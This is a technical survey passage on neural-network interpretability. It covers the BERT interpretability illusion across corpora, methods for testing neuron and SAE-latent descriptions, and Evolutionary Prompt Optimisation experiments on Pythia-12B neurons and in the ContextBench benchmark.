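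The main example is neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The Quora questions that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton. The top Wikipedia sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. The top sentences from novels described characters pulling something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Someone who had searched only the Quora questions could easily have concluded that the neuron responds to songs.

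### The annotation experiment

The researchers ran BERT on 624,712 texts from four corpora: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 texts from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. They represented each text by the last layer's 768 activations at a marker that BERT adds to its input. Each activation belongs to one neuron, and a text's score along a random direction is the dot product of its activations with that direction.

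For each neuron or direction, two annotators read the ten highest-scoring sentences from a corpus and looked for a property that at least three of the ten shared, such as the same length or the phrase "coat of arms". The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or a random sample.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | Only one did | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
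|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

The top sentences clearly had more in common than random ones. But the patterns changed with the corpus, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. That average may be based on few neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe the sample as 25 neurons, but 25 is the sum of their counts for the four corpora (5, 8, 6 and 6), so these annotations can't cover 25 neurons in every corpus.

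Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, much as Szegedy and colleagues had found for images. The BERT result suggests a different explanation from theirs. The top inputs for almost any direction may look coherent, whether or not the direction represents anything. However, BERT's last layer has no function such as ReLU to align features with single neurons, so the result may not apply to layers that do. An informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested that they have the same problem.

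### Why each corpus gives a different pattern

The first explanation is that each corpus covers only part of BERT's activation space. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, the sentences clustered by corpus, and a linear classifier could separate the corpora with high accuracy. Each sentence can be pictured as a point on a page, with the neuron's activation increasing to the right. If Quora questions fill the top half and Wikipedia sentences the bottom half, the rightmost sentences in the two groups may be far apart and about different subjects.

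This explains why the patterns differ, but not why each top ten has a pattern at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that sentences close together in BERT's space tend to resemble one another, so the top ten will share something if they come from the same neighbourhood. To test this, they computed the dot products between pairs of top sentences, and those between each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the corpus. They made a histogram of each set and measured the overlap:

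L = Σ min(h₁(i), h₂(i)) / Σ max(h₁(i), h₂(i))

where h₁(i) and h₂(i) are the heights of the two histograms in bin i. For example, histograms with heights (4, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) give L = 3/7, or about 0.43. If the top sentences are as close to one another as they are to their nearest neighbours, L is near 1.

The average was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without (p = 0.0004). The researchers conclude that the patterns come mainly from local neighbourhoods. The difference is evidence that neighbourhoods play some role, but it is hard to tell how large that role is, because both values are close to zero on a scale that runs to 1 and depend on the width of the bins.

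The illusion remained when the researchers removed the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest, and even the farthest 10%, so a few unusual sentences did not produce the whole effect. Such sentences were still common in the neurons' top tens. In the Quora corpus, the farthest 1% of questions filled 48% of the places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 top tens.

The last explanation is that people readily see patterns. At least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another recorded 40 in 25. Any single label is therefore unreliable, but the tendency to see patterns can't explain the gap between 80% and 14%, because the annotators did not know which sets were random.

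### Global, corpus-specific and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point. If mathematics is a global concept, moving in its direction leads to more mathematical sentences in any kind of text.
- A corpus-specific concept also has a direction, but the direction has this meaning only in the region that one corpus occupies.
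- A local concept has no direction. Mathematical sentences might form a cluster, for instance, without any direction along which mathematics keeps becoming more common.

The researchers looked for the first two by using single words as stand-ins for concepts. They sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, divided it into five equal groups, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. The probability of this happening in a random order is 2/5!, or 1.7%. They examined 915 words common in all four corpora.

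Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady change. Only 1.6% rose in all four corpora or fell in all four. That is still far more than the 0.06% expected from multiplying the rates for each corpus, so some directions have a consistent meaning. The words that changed steadily along the most neurons were mostly quotation marks and common words such as "can", "is" and "are".

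Such a global concept is easy to miss in a neuron's ten top sentences. Each sentence involves many concepts, and the ten may share some other concept by chance. If a neuron combined ten global concepts through superposition, its top ten sentences might include one example of each and show no pattern.

### Would better sampling have exposed neuron 221?

The researchers' main recommendation is to search several corpora, as doing so revealed the problem with neuron 221. Keeping the results separate matters because the activation ranges of the top ten sentences from two corpora overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the rest, every sentence in one top ten had a higher activation than every sentence in the other, so merging the corpora would have hidden one of the patterns completely.

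*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses The Pile, a corpus of many smaller datasets, and reports that the top prompts for each neuron it studies came from at least two of them. This gives some protection against patterns specific to one dataset, though two datasets may still contain similar text. Optimised prompts are another way to look beyond a particular corpus.

Sampling weaker activations from one corpus can show whether a pattern is local to the top activations, but not whether it is specific to that corpus. If the song pattern is local, it should weaken among Quora questions with moderate activations. If it is corpus-specific, songs should become steadily more common as activation rises across the whole range, and even a careful sample from Quora would support the wrong description. Researchers therefore need to sample the whole range in each corpus.

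*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) had a language model write descriptions of SAE latents, and the descriptions scored significantly better when the model received examples from the whole activation range instead of only the top. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) objects that low activations may give ambiguous interpretations. That is a reason to label weak examples as weak, but not to leave them out, since that would hide the ambiguity.

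### Testing what a description predicts

If a description such as "questions about songs" is correct, texts that fit it should activate the neuron and other texts should not. Wikipedia sentences with dates also activate neuron 221, which contradicts the second prediction. Testing the first would require sentences about songs in several styles, because a set written entirely as Quora questions could repeat the original mistake.

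Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested both predictions on descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Steven Bills and colleagues had published these descriptions earlier that year, with a score for each. To compute the score, GPT-4 used the description to predict the neuron's activations on ten texts, and the score was the correlation with the real activations. Huang and colleagues took 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, and proceeded as follows:

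1. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence.
2. The researchers checked which of these activated the neuron.
3. They searched a large corpus for other texts that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those fitted the description.

On average, 64% of the texts that fitted a neuron's description activated it, and 50% of the texts that activated it fitted the description. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active for Wednesday and for a sentence about Philadelphia, but not for Thursday. The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, but even with that threshold, 36% of the fitting texts did not activate the neuron.

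The original scores didn't reflect these errors because they were based on five of the neuron's top examples and five random texts. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that at least one of the five random texts does, so the mistake will almost never affect the score.

The same weakness affects SAE latents. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) asked a language model to write new texts similar to those that activate a latent, without giving it a written description. Of 1,347 latents that seemed easy to interpret, 82 were active for half or fewer of their new texts. The texts were good imitations, since human raters found 79% of the texts that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with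 83% of those that activated it. The overall failure rate may be higher, because Tian and colleagues first excluded most latents, including rare ones and those that needed a long context.

Random texts are also too easy as examples that should not activate a latent. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed 722 latents that experts had described by hand and found only 235 different descriptions. The most common, "plural nouns", applied to 101 latents. A random text without plural nouns cannot show how these latents differ. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder examples, in which a similar latent is active but the one being described is not. It also writes descriptions from examples across the activation range and tests them on separate articles.

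*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured how well short descriptions predict the activations of neurons in image models over all of ImageNet's validation images. Online raters marked whether each description applied to a sample of images. The researchers sampled informative images more often and corrected for this in their estimates. Across 200 neurons in two networks, the five methods they compared had average correlations between 0.12 and 0.19. The best method was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations. The low correlations partly reflect rating errors and the limit of one concept per neuron, but they also show that a short label usually captures little of a neuron's behaviour.

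### Several descriptions for one unit

If a unit responds to several kinds of text, a single description has to be vague or incomplete. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each unit five descriptions. PRISM collects 1,000 excerpts spread over the top 1% of the unit's activations on a corpus of web pages. A clustering program sorts the excerpts into five groups by meaning, and a language model describes each group from the 20 excerpts in it that activate the unit most.

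To score a description, the researchers had a language model write texts that fit it, then compared the unit's activations on those texts and on control texts. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a fitting text activates the unit more than a control text does, so 0.5 is chance. The comparison is with GPT-4's single descriptions for GPT-2 XL, and with a method that also considers how a unit affects the model's output for the other models.

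| Units | Best of PRISM's five | Average of the five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The 0.85 for GPT-2 XL is the best score from five descriptions, which gives it an advantage over the 0.64. When the researchers gave neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. PRISM therefore usually finds at least one informative description for these neurons, but its average description is no better than GPT-4's. The scores also don't measure whether the five descriptions together cover what the neuron responds to.

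PRISM has no clear advantage on SAE latents. This may be partly because the measure's published formula gives no credit when both texts leave a latent at zero, which often happens with sparse latents. The researchers acknowledge that their descriptions depend on the corpus and cite the BERT study as a warning.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) let the number of descriptions per neuron vary. Their system splits an initial broad description into simple conditions, groups similar ones, and revises a description for each group according to how well it predicts activations. It found about five concepts per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B but only two or three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Revision raised the correlation with real activations by roughly 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in one layer of Llama. The examples came from two corpora, one of chatbot conversations and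 one of web pages. Liu and colleagues merged the corpora before writing the descriptions, so their results can't show whether a neuron would have received different descriptions from each corpus.

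## Searching for fluent prompts: the Pythia-12B neuron experiments

Dataset search can only return text that is already in the corpus, which is one reason BERT's neurons seemed to respond to different things in different corpora. A search that generates its own text does not have this limit. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) introduced one such method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO). It replaces the tokens of a prompt one at a time to raise an activation, and is designed to keep the prompt plausible as text.

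They tested EPO on Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion weights. It has 36 layers and was trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., *Pythia*, 2023).

### Why gradient ascent fails on text

In *What does BERT dream of?* (2020), Bäuerle and Wexler tried to adapt feature visualisation to BERT. They explain the difficulty by comparing words with pixels. A pixel can change gradually from green to red, but there is nothing halfway between the words "green" and "red".

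One way around this is to search over embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts tokens. These numbers can change by small amounts, but the search usually ends at a list that belongs to no token. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, ran an unconstrained search for 924 of BERT's neurons. The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best real word for each neuron. But their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was only 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimised input was not the word that activated the neuron most.

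Baeumel and colleagues argue that explanations based on real words are unfaithful, because such words reach only about 3% of a neuron's potential activation. But BERT only ever receives real tokens, so the other 97% may matter as little as an image classifier's response to noise. Their other main result is more informative. When they optimised one input for 250 to 450 neurons that a particular word activates strongly, the result seemed close to real words. This suggests that BERT spreads a word's identity over hundreds of neurons.

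A less drastic approach is to feed the model a weighted mixture of tokens and gradually force the mixture towards a single token. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, did this with a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. The weight of token v at one position in the text is

p_v = exp[(log π_v + g_v)/τ] / Σ_w exp[(log π_w + g_w)/τ]

where the search adjusts the probabilities π, g is random noise that encourages exploration, and τ is a temperature that falls during the search. Suppose there are only two tokens, with π at 0.6 and 0.4, and ignore the noise. At τ = 1 the weights are also 0.6 and 0.4. At τ = 0.1 they are 0.98 and 0.02, so the input is almost a single token.

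This worked on Imaginet, a small model trained on image captions. For one unit, the best five-word sequence in the corpus, "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", had an activation of 48.4, while the optimised sequence, "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", reached 64.5. Real captions nearly always contain words such as "a" and "the", so the top captions can't show whether a unit's activation depends on them. The optimised sequences for the part of the model that predicts visual features rarely contained such words, so that part apparently doesn't use them.

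On BERT, the same technique was unreliable. Bäuerle and Wexler started each search from one of the ten sentences that activated a neuron most, and the search often failed to match even the starting activation. In one case, "hands" would have activated the neuron most at the position they were changing, but the search gave it a low weight early on and could not recover it as the temperature fell. In another case, a neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the words with the most similar embeddings, so there was no gradient to guide the search toward "for".

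### Measuring fluency

EPO avoids mixtures and works with real tokens throughout. It still needs a natural prior, because real tokens in an arbitrary order are gibberish. For this it uses a language model's own estimate of how probable the text is. For a prompt t with n tokens, the mean cross-entropy is

H(t) = −(1/n) Σ log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1})

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Lower values mean more fluent text. Perplexity is exp[H(t)]. If a prompt has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the mean cross-entropy is (0.69 + 2.30 + 3.91)/3 = 2.30 and the perplexity is 10. On average, the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among ten equally likely tokens.

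Perplexities are only comparable between texts of similar length, because the first few tokens have little context and are hard to predict. All the EPO prompts were 12 tokens long, so Thompson and colleagues measured 12-token excerpts from the Pile. The average cross-entropy was 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 40 at the average, 120 at one standard deviation above it and 365 at two. They treated prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, or a perplexity of about 400, as within the normal range. This limit is generous, since only the few percent of real excerpts that are hardest to predict exceed it.

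The researchers studied neurons in Pythia-12B and used the same model to score fluency. Any other model that divides text into the same tokens could be used for scoring instead, and in the researchers' experience, larger models led to prompts that people found easier to understand.

### Gradients that suggest replacements

Suppose a program tries to improve a 12-token prompt by replacing one token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 600,000 possible replacements, and running the model on each would take far too long. A gradient can estimate the effect of all of them at once.

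To compute it, the program writes each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary. The entry for the actual token is 1 and all others are 0. Backpropagation then gives the derivative of the objective L with respect to every entry, including those that are 0. Replacing token v with token w at position j lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change is

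ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂x_{j,w} − ∂L/∂x_{j,v}

Suppose the derivative at some position is 0.5 for the current token, "cat", 2.1 for "puppy" and 1.4 for "leash". The estimated gain from replacing "cat" is then 1.6 for "puppy" and 0.9 for "leash". *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that a single backward pass gives such estimates for every possible replacement, which avoids running a forward pass for each one.

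The estimate is rough because it assumes that the objective changes linearly from one token to the other. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *GlitchMiner* that this assumption becomes less accurate the farther apart the two embeddings are. HotFlip, the 2018 method that introduced the idea, nevertheless relied on the single best estimate at each step.

Later methods use the gradient only to make a shortlist. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) took the most promising tokens for one position, ran the model on each and kept the best. The aim was to find a few words that, placed after a sentence from a film review, would make a language model complete the text with a word that revealed whether the review was positive. For RoBERTa, the search returned "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". RoBERTa classified 91% of the sentences correctly with these words, compared with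 85% with a prompt the researchers had written. Since gibberish can work better than a sensible prompt, a search for natural text needs a penalty for unnatural text.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, shortlists replacement tokens for every position in the prompt, tests a random selection of them and keeps the best. EPO adds a fluency penalty and works on several prompts at once.

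### How EPO works

For a feature f, EPO tries to maximise

L(t) = f(t) − λH(t)

where f(t) is the activation and λ sets how much fluency matters. A single value of λ would not suit every neuron, because activations have different ranges and some features may only appear in unusual text. EPO therefore uses eight values between 0.1 and 10, each about 1.9 times the one before. In the Pythia experiments, each run went as follows:

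1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens.
2. Backpropagate from the full objective, including the fluency term, to the one-hot vectors of each prompt.
3. At each position, shortlist the 512 tokens with the most promising derivatives.
4. Make 32 copies, or children, of each prompt. In each child, replace the token at one random position with a random token from the shortlist for that position.
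5. Run the model on all 256 children and record the activation and cross-entropy of each.
6. For each of the eight values of λ, select the child with the highest L. These are the next eight prompts, and the same child can fill several places.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until there have been 300 rounds.

Allowing one child to fill several places worked much better than requiring eight different children. A likely reason is that a good prompt for one value of λ is often a good starting point for others.

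Every 30 rounds, the algorithm also restarts. It draws a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keeps the best prompt for that value and discards the other seven. The results are worse at first because only one prompt is left, but within ten rounds they are usually better than before at every level of fluency. Restarting the whole population from one prompt can help the search move away from prompts that have stopped improving.

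Each run produces a Pareto frontier of prompts, ranging from the most fluent to the most activating. The researcher can compare these prompts and decide how much fluency to give up for higher activation.

### Three prompts for "dog"

Thompson and colleagues first tried EPO on Pythia's predictions, where it is easy to judge whether a prompt makes sense. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The researchers set f(t) to the logit for "dog" minus the highest logit for any other token, so a positive value means that "dog" is the most probable next token. They rejected prompts that contained the letters "dog", because otherwise the search would often just repeat the word.

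Two runs produced a frontier of seven prompts. For three of them, the objective works out as follows:

| Prompt | Logit difference | Perplexity | Cross-entropy | L at λ = 10 | L at λ = 1 | L at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" | −1.58 | 72 | 4.28 | −44.4 | −5.86 | −2.01 |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 208 | 5.34 | −50.1 | −2.10 | 2.71 |
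| A string that begins "canine reading Bh triv" | 4.62 | 18,840 | 9.84 | −93.8 | −5.22 | 3.64 |

Among these three, λ = 10 selects the sentence about animals, λ = 1 selects the "canine not running" prompt and λ = 0.1 selects the gibberish. The sentence about animals reads best, but another token is about five times as probable as "dog" after it. After "canine not running", "dog" is about 25 times as probable as any other token. The gibberish raises this to about 100 times, but it is far outside the normal range of fluency.

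Including all seven prompts in the comparison slightly changes which are best at the two ends of the λ range. At λ = 10, the best is a version of the sentence about animals that ends in "startle your", with a logit difference of 0.97 and a perplexity of 91. At λ = 0.1, it is another "canine" prompt, with a logit difference of 4.57 and a perplexity of 6,718. The version that ends in "startle a" would be best only if λ were raised to about 11. It is still on the frontier because no other prompt is both more fluent and better at predicting "dog".

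For the target "grand", one prompt ended with "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its". It had a logit difference of 3.48 and a perplexity of 115. A reader can easily guess that the model was predicting "grand opening". The penalty worked as intended here, producing an effective prompt that also suggests why it works.

### Six neurons, one run each

Neurons inside the network were harder to interpret. Thompson and colleagues chose six without looking at them first, one each in layers 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 and 27, and ran EPO once on each. From each run, they picked the prompt that most activated the neuron among those with a perplexity below 100.

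For the neuron in layer 12, this was "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un", with an activation of 4.95. All seven prompts on its frontier contained "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and ended in "un", so the neuron may respond when a word such as "unscathed" is about to follow. For the neuron in layer 27, the result was "wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m", and it is hard to conclude anything from this.

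A fixed limit on perplexity can also hide a neuron's response. The layer 7 neuron reached an activation of only 0.22 on its best prompt with perplexity below 100, but 1.98 on a prompt at 112 and 3.41 on one at 3,100. A researcher who saw only the first value might have concluded that the search had failed, even though slightly less fluent text produced a clear response.

Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements at each position of a finished prompt to find out which tokens mattered. If the worst replacement removes most of the activation, the position matters. If even the best replacement does so, the activation depends on that exact token or a very similar one. The neuron in layer 2 depended on the last few tokens, while those in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier ones.

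### A neuron that responds to examples

The most detailed study concerned L10.N5, which is neuron 5 in layer 10. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on it 60 times from different random prompts. Above an activation of 5, almost all the prompts contained a phrase that introduces an example. The endings of some of them show the range:

| Ending of the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
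| "so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| "so if" | 6.52 | 4.95 |
| "(i.e" | 5.37 | 4.95 |
| "ejemplo" (Spanish for "example") | 7.64 | 9.66 |
| "Exsample" | 5.04 | 3.89 |
| "(For exampl," | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| "(ie example, if" | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| "for EX'd example" | 8.85 | 7.25 |
| "example f.ie." | 7.43 | 8.02 |

The misspellings are a good argument for the method, because dataset search would find "exmaple", another spelling that excites the neuron, only if the corpus contained it and it ranked near the top. The combined phrases may be even more useful. Few people write "ie example, if", yet the prompt that ends this way is about as fluent overall as an average excerpt from the Pile. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron detects several phrases at once and responds more strongly when more of them are present. They think "example f.ie." probably works by activating separate parts of the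 network that detect "example" and "i.e.".

This is a plausible hypothesis about the mechanism, but the prompts alone do not establish it. The ordinary phrase "so for example" had a higher activation in a fluent prompt (7.34) than "ie example, if" did (6.71). The rest of the text also varies between prompts and clearly affects the activation, since the same ending, "so for example", reached 10.13 in a less fluent prompt. Of the 14 prompts the paper lists, three contain "percent" or "percentage" and three others contain "specific" or "specified". Perhaps the neuron also responds to the kind of instructions that are often followed by an example. A better test would keep the first part of a prompt fixed, change only the final phrase and check whether combinations produce higher activations than each phrase alone.

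Many unrelated prompts also produced activations below 5, so "responds to examples" describes only the upper part of the neuron's range. Unlike the study of InceptionV1's curve detector, this study does not estimate how much of the neuron's activity in ordinary text fits the description.

The experiment compared the EPO prompts with the 64 most activating examples in 500 million tokens of the Pile. The prompts covered the same range of fluency and activation as the real examples and extended well beyond it. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is close to typical text, EPO reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the real examples, so at least for this neuron, its higher activations do not depend on gibberish. But the search covered only about 0.15% of the Pile's 334 billion tokens, and a longer search might find real examples with equally high activations.

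### A neuron without a clear subject

Neuron 1000 in layer 3 (L3.N1000) gave a much less tidy result. Its most activating prompts included words for components, such as "nodal", "modules" and "subsystem", but also list numbers such as "1:" and "2:", and the word "depending". Its activation depended mainly on the last few tokens, as is often the case for neurons in early layers. EPO again beat the best real example, which had an activation of 4.6 and a cross-entropy of 4.3, but the stronger response did not make the neuron easier to describe.

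A researcher can at least say what L10.N5's strongest activations have in common. L3.N1000 has several unrelated triggers even among its strongest activations, so no choice of λ will produce one prompt that represents it. A better search can't fix this, because the problem is the choice of a single neuron as the thing to explain. Thompson and colleagues expected SAE latents to be more suitable targets, and *ContextBench* (2025) later used them.

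### Random directions

Thompson and colleagues studied only two neurons in detail, so a broader test is useful. They also tested the residual stream, a list of 5,120 numbers for each token, to which every layer of Pythia-12B adds its output. They drew 50 random directions in each of seven layers, from layer 4 to layer 28, and searched for prompts whose activations pointed as far as possible along each direction. To put the numbers on a common scale, they subtracted the average residual stream activation and divided by the standard deviation before taking the dot product with each direction.

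They compared three sources of prompts: 1,024 prompts of random tokens, 100 million tokens from the Pile, and EPO. Some directions are easier to reach than others, so they expressed each result as

z = (a − μ)/σ

where a is the dot product for a prompt, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the random prompts for the same direction.

With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached the highest values. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, EPO did slightly worse than searching the Pile, although the results were broadly similar. The limit did not apply to texts from the Pile, because real text was treated as natural by definition. This may have helped searching the Pile a little, since some real excerpts have a cross-entropy above 6.

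These results weaken the case for using EPO to find natural text that strongly activates a feature. On L10.N5, EPO beat a corpus sample five times as large at the same fluency, but that result comes from 60 runs on one neuron. On the random directions, a far larger sample, EPO did no better than real text when its prompts had to look natural. Its clearer advantage is in finding text outside the normal range.

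The test also measures only how strongly EPO can steer the network's activations, not whether the prompts explain anything, because a random direction need not correspond to any feature. The high z values show that EPO could steer activations in all seven layers, though less strongly in the middle ones.

In this test, making the prompts fluent required a large drop in alignment. Thompson and colleagues measured how fluent the prompts became when they accepted alignments below the maximum. At three standard deviations below the maximum, the cross-entropies of the most fluent prompts had nearly the same distribution as those of text from the Pile.

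### When each search is cheaper

One EPO run took about 200 seconds on a single RTX A6000 graphics processor. Most of the computation is running the model on the children, which total about 920,000 tokens (300 rounds, 256 children per round and 12 tokens per child). The run also includes 2,400 backward passes, one for each prompt in each round.

A search through 500 million tokens processes about as much text as 540 EPO runs. But one pass through a corpus can cover thousands of neurons, while EPO needs at least one new run for each. With one run per neuron, EPO takes less compute for up to about 540 neurons. With 60 runs per neuron, as L10.N5 had, the limit falls to about nine. These estimates are rough because they ignore the backward passes and assume that every token takes the same amount of compute.

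For a single neuron, EPO clearly takes less compute than searching the corpus. The 60 runs on L10.N5 would take a little over three hours and process about 55 million tokens, a ninth of the corpus sample. For the 350 random directions, EPO takes more compute. Even with one run per direction, it would process about 320 million tokens, while a single pass through 100 million tokens of the Pile could have covered all of them.

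### Runs that get stuck

A single run of the search is unreliable. Across the 60 runs on L10.N5, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. The worst run never reached activations above 5, where phrases about examples dominate. Anyone relying on that run alone would have missed the neuron's most distinctive behaviour and had no sign that anything was wrong. A puzzling prompt for any of the six neurons that received one run each may likewise reflect a poor search.

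This happens because EPO changes one token at a time, so it can get stuck at a local maximum, a prompt that no single replacement improves. This is common with two-token words. Suppose swapping one two-token word for another would make the prompt more natural and increase the activation. Replacing only one of the two tokens creates a nonsense word, which raises the cross-entropy without necessarily raising the activation. EPO would have to replace both tokens at once, which it cannot do.

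The settings affect this too. With a shortlist of 32 tokens per position instead of 512, the search settled faster, but the prompts were much less fluent. Thompson and colleagues think it may be best to start with a short list and lengthen it during the run. They did not search systematically for good settings, and they warn that EPO produces no fluent text with poor ones. The range of λ suits activations of roughly the same size as the cross-entropy, so a target with values in the hundreds would need larger penalties. Cardoso and colleagues later found that larger penalties hindered the search on their latents.

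Thompson and colleagues suggest several changes, such as letting the search insert and delete tokens, or averaging the gradient over several similar prompts to make the estimates more reliable. They also see some benefit in runs that end at different prompts, because together the results show a wider range of what excites a neuron. They would most like a search that deliberately looks for prompts that excite the same neuron through different parts of the network. For L10.N5, it might find one prompt that excites the neuron through "example" and another that does so through "i.e.", which would help test whether the neuron really combines the two.

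## Fluent prompts for sparse autoencoder latents: the ContextBench results

Thompson and colleagues expected EPO to work better on SAE latents than on neurons. Later in 2024, Shabalin and colleagues applied EPO to latents from two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. Cardoso and colleagues describe the resulting prompts as moderately interpretable.

### First trials on GPT-2 Small and Gemma

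One of the first targets was a latent in GPT-2 Small that seemed to respond to text about legalisation. On the first try, EPO found a mostly readable prompt that activated the latent more strongly than any example in the team's corpus. But that corpus had only about 3 million tokens, while Thompson and colleagues searched 500 million for their Pythia neuron, so its best example was easier to beat.

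The team then tried to excite two latents on the same token: the legalisation latent and one that responds to Wonder Woman. Adding the two activations a and b would let the search raise one and ignore the other. Apart from a small offset, they used

(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

which rewards balance. Activations of 10 and 0 give a score of 10, while activations of 5 and 5 give 5,120. EPO found a prompt that clearly excited both latents on one token, although neither reached its maximum. The researchers spent a few minutes trying to write such a prompt themselves and failed. Their sentence about Wonder Woman campaigning for cannabis excited the latents on different tokens. However, EPO succeeded only when the fluency penalty was very weak.

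Cardoso and colleagues later used the same kind of objective and found that some pairs of latents can't both be strongly activated at a single position, because each responds only to its own short phrase. They had more success when at least one latent responded to a broad topic. One of their prompts contained "Stark magnet", which combined a latent for Marvel films with a latent for magnets.

Shabalin and colleagues first thought that one Gemma latent responded to statements that something is prohibited. The prompts EPO produced for it were mostly about meetings, so they concluded that their interpretation was wrong. That conclusion may be premature, because they maximised the dot product with the latent's decoder direction, which need not match the encoder direction that determines whether the latent activates. A prompt about meetings could therefore score highly while the latent's activation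 stayed at zero.

ContextBench reports a related problem with a latent that responds to repeated tokens. One of the prompts generated for this latent included the word fragment "shenan", which was not repeated. The authors suspected that the search had chosen a token that the latent's direction makes the model more likely to predict, not one that activates the latent.

### Three kinds of variety

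Robert Graham, Edward Stevinson and colleagues released *ContextBench*, a benchmark of 715 tasks, in June 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They present their work as the first application of such methods to SAE latents in language models. The GPT-2 and Gemma trials came earlier, but the *ContextBench* comparison is much larger and more systematic.

The benchmark includes 205 latents from the later layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers picked them by hand to vary in three ways:

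- Density is the proportion of tokens that activate the latent. For Gemma, they called a density below 0.1% low and one above 0.5% high.
- Vocabulary diversity is the range of tokens that activate it. A latent for the word "off" has low diversity, and one for German text has high diversity.
- Locality is how concentrated the activation is. A latent for question marks is active on single tokens, while one for French can be active throughout a paragraph.

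Each property has three levels, and the set includes at least two latents for each of the 27 combinations. The researchers excluded latents that were active on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens, and they looked for interesting examples. The results therefore don't show how well EPO would work on a typical latent.

### What counts as fluent

EPO ran three times for each latent, starting from a different random piece of web text each time. Each run had 150 rounds and produced prompts of 36 tokens. The main score is the highest activation at any token, divided by the latent's highest activation in examples from a training corpus. Only prompts with a mean cross-entropy between 3 and 9 count. The upper limit excludes gibberish, and the lower limit excludes text that just repeats the same word.

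This range corresponds to perplexities from 20 to about 8,100. The researchers say they chose it to match human-written text, but the upper limit seems far too loose. Thompson and colleagues used a limit of 6, which was already generous, and by their measurements of the Pile, 9 is almost five standard deviations above average. Their prompt ending in "example f.ie." had a cross-entropy of 8.02 and would have counted as fluent under this range. Scores from different language models are only roughly comparable, but the longer prompts in *ContextBench* should make natural text easier to predict.

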